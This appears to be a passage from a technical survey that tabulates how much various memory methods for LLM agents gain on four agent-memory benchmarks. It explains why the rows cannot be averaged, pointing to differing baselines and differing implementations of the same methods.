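The table gives each method's gain over an agent without memory, in percentage points. Where a benchmark has several parts, the cell shows the smallest and largest gain across them. The parts are three question sets for MemEvolve, the three kinds of action task for EvoMemBench, and three models for EvoAgentBench. The Evo-Memory columns use Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average and compare against two different agents without lasting memory.

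| Method | Evo-Memory, over baseline | Evo-Memory, over ReAct | MemEvolve | EvoMemBench | EvoAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval of past runs (ExpRAG or embedding search) | +39 | +6 | – | +4.1 to +20.5 | – |
| ReMem | +54 | +21 | – | – | – |
| ExpeL | – | – | −5.0 to −1.8 | – | – |
| AWM | +25 | −8 | −1.8 to +2.0 | +7.8 to +9.5 | – |
| ReasoningBank | – | – | – | +8.5 to +23.5 | +0.4 to +3.6 |
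| Dynamic Cheatsheet | +26 | −7 | −4.0 to +1.8 | – | – |
| ACE | – | – | – | −2.0 to +3.7 | – |
| GEPA | – | – | – | – | +1.2 to +5.7 |
| Mem0 | +26 | −7 | – | +1.5 to +8.9 | – |
| A-MEM | +23 | −10 | – | +7.4 to +14.5 | – |
| Memento | – | – | – | – | −2.4 to +1.5 |
| MemEvolve | – | – | +3.5 to +5.0 | +2.2 to +12.5 | – |

None of these benchmarks includes Reflexion, so the APEX comparison is still the best recent guide to it.

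Averaging a row would be meaningless, mainly because the "no memory" baseline is a different agent in each column. On the same Evo-Memory tasks, Mem0 gains 26 points or loses seven, depending on whether the baseline agent thinks before it acts. AWM scored 72.4% on 170 WebWalkerQA questions in both MemEvolve's comparison and EvoMemBench, but its gain was 1.2 points in the first and 11.2 in the second, because the agents without memory scored 71.2% and 61.2%.

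DeepSeek-V3.2 without memory scored 69.4% on WebWalkerQA in *MemEvolve* and 61.2% in EvoMemBench. This 8.2-point difference is larger than most of the gains in the table. A different agent program can account for a gap of that size even when the model is the same.

In Evo-Memory, the memory starts empty and grows during the test, so early tasks get little help from it. In EvoAgentBench, the memory is complete before the test starts, and every test task has a related training task.

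The same method name can refer to different implementations. EvolveLab's version of AWM retrieves workflows by similarity, unlike the original. EvoMemBench sets the top-k to 3 for action tasks, while ReasoningBank's default is 1. A table row can therefore combine results from systems that give the agent different amounts of text.
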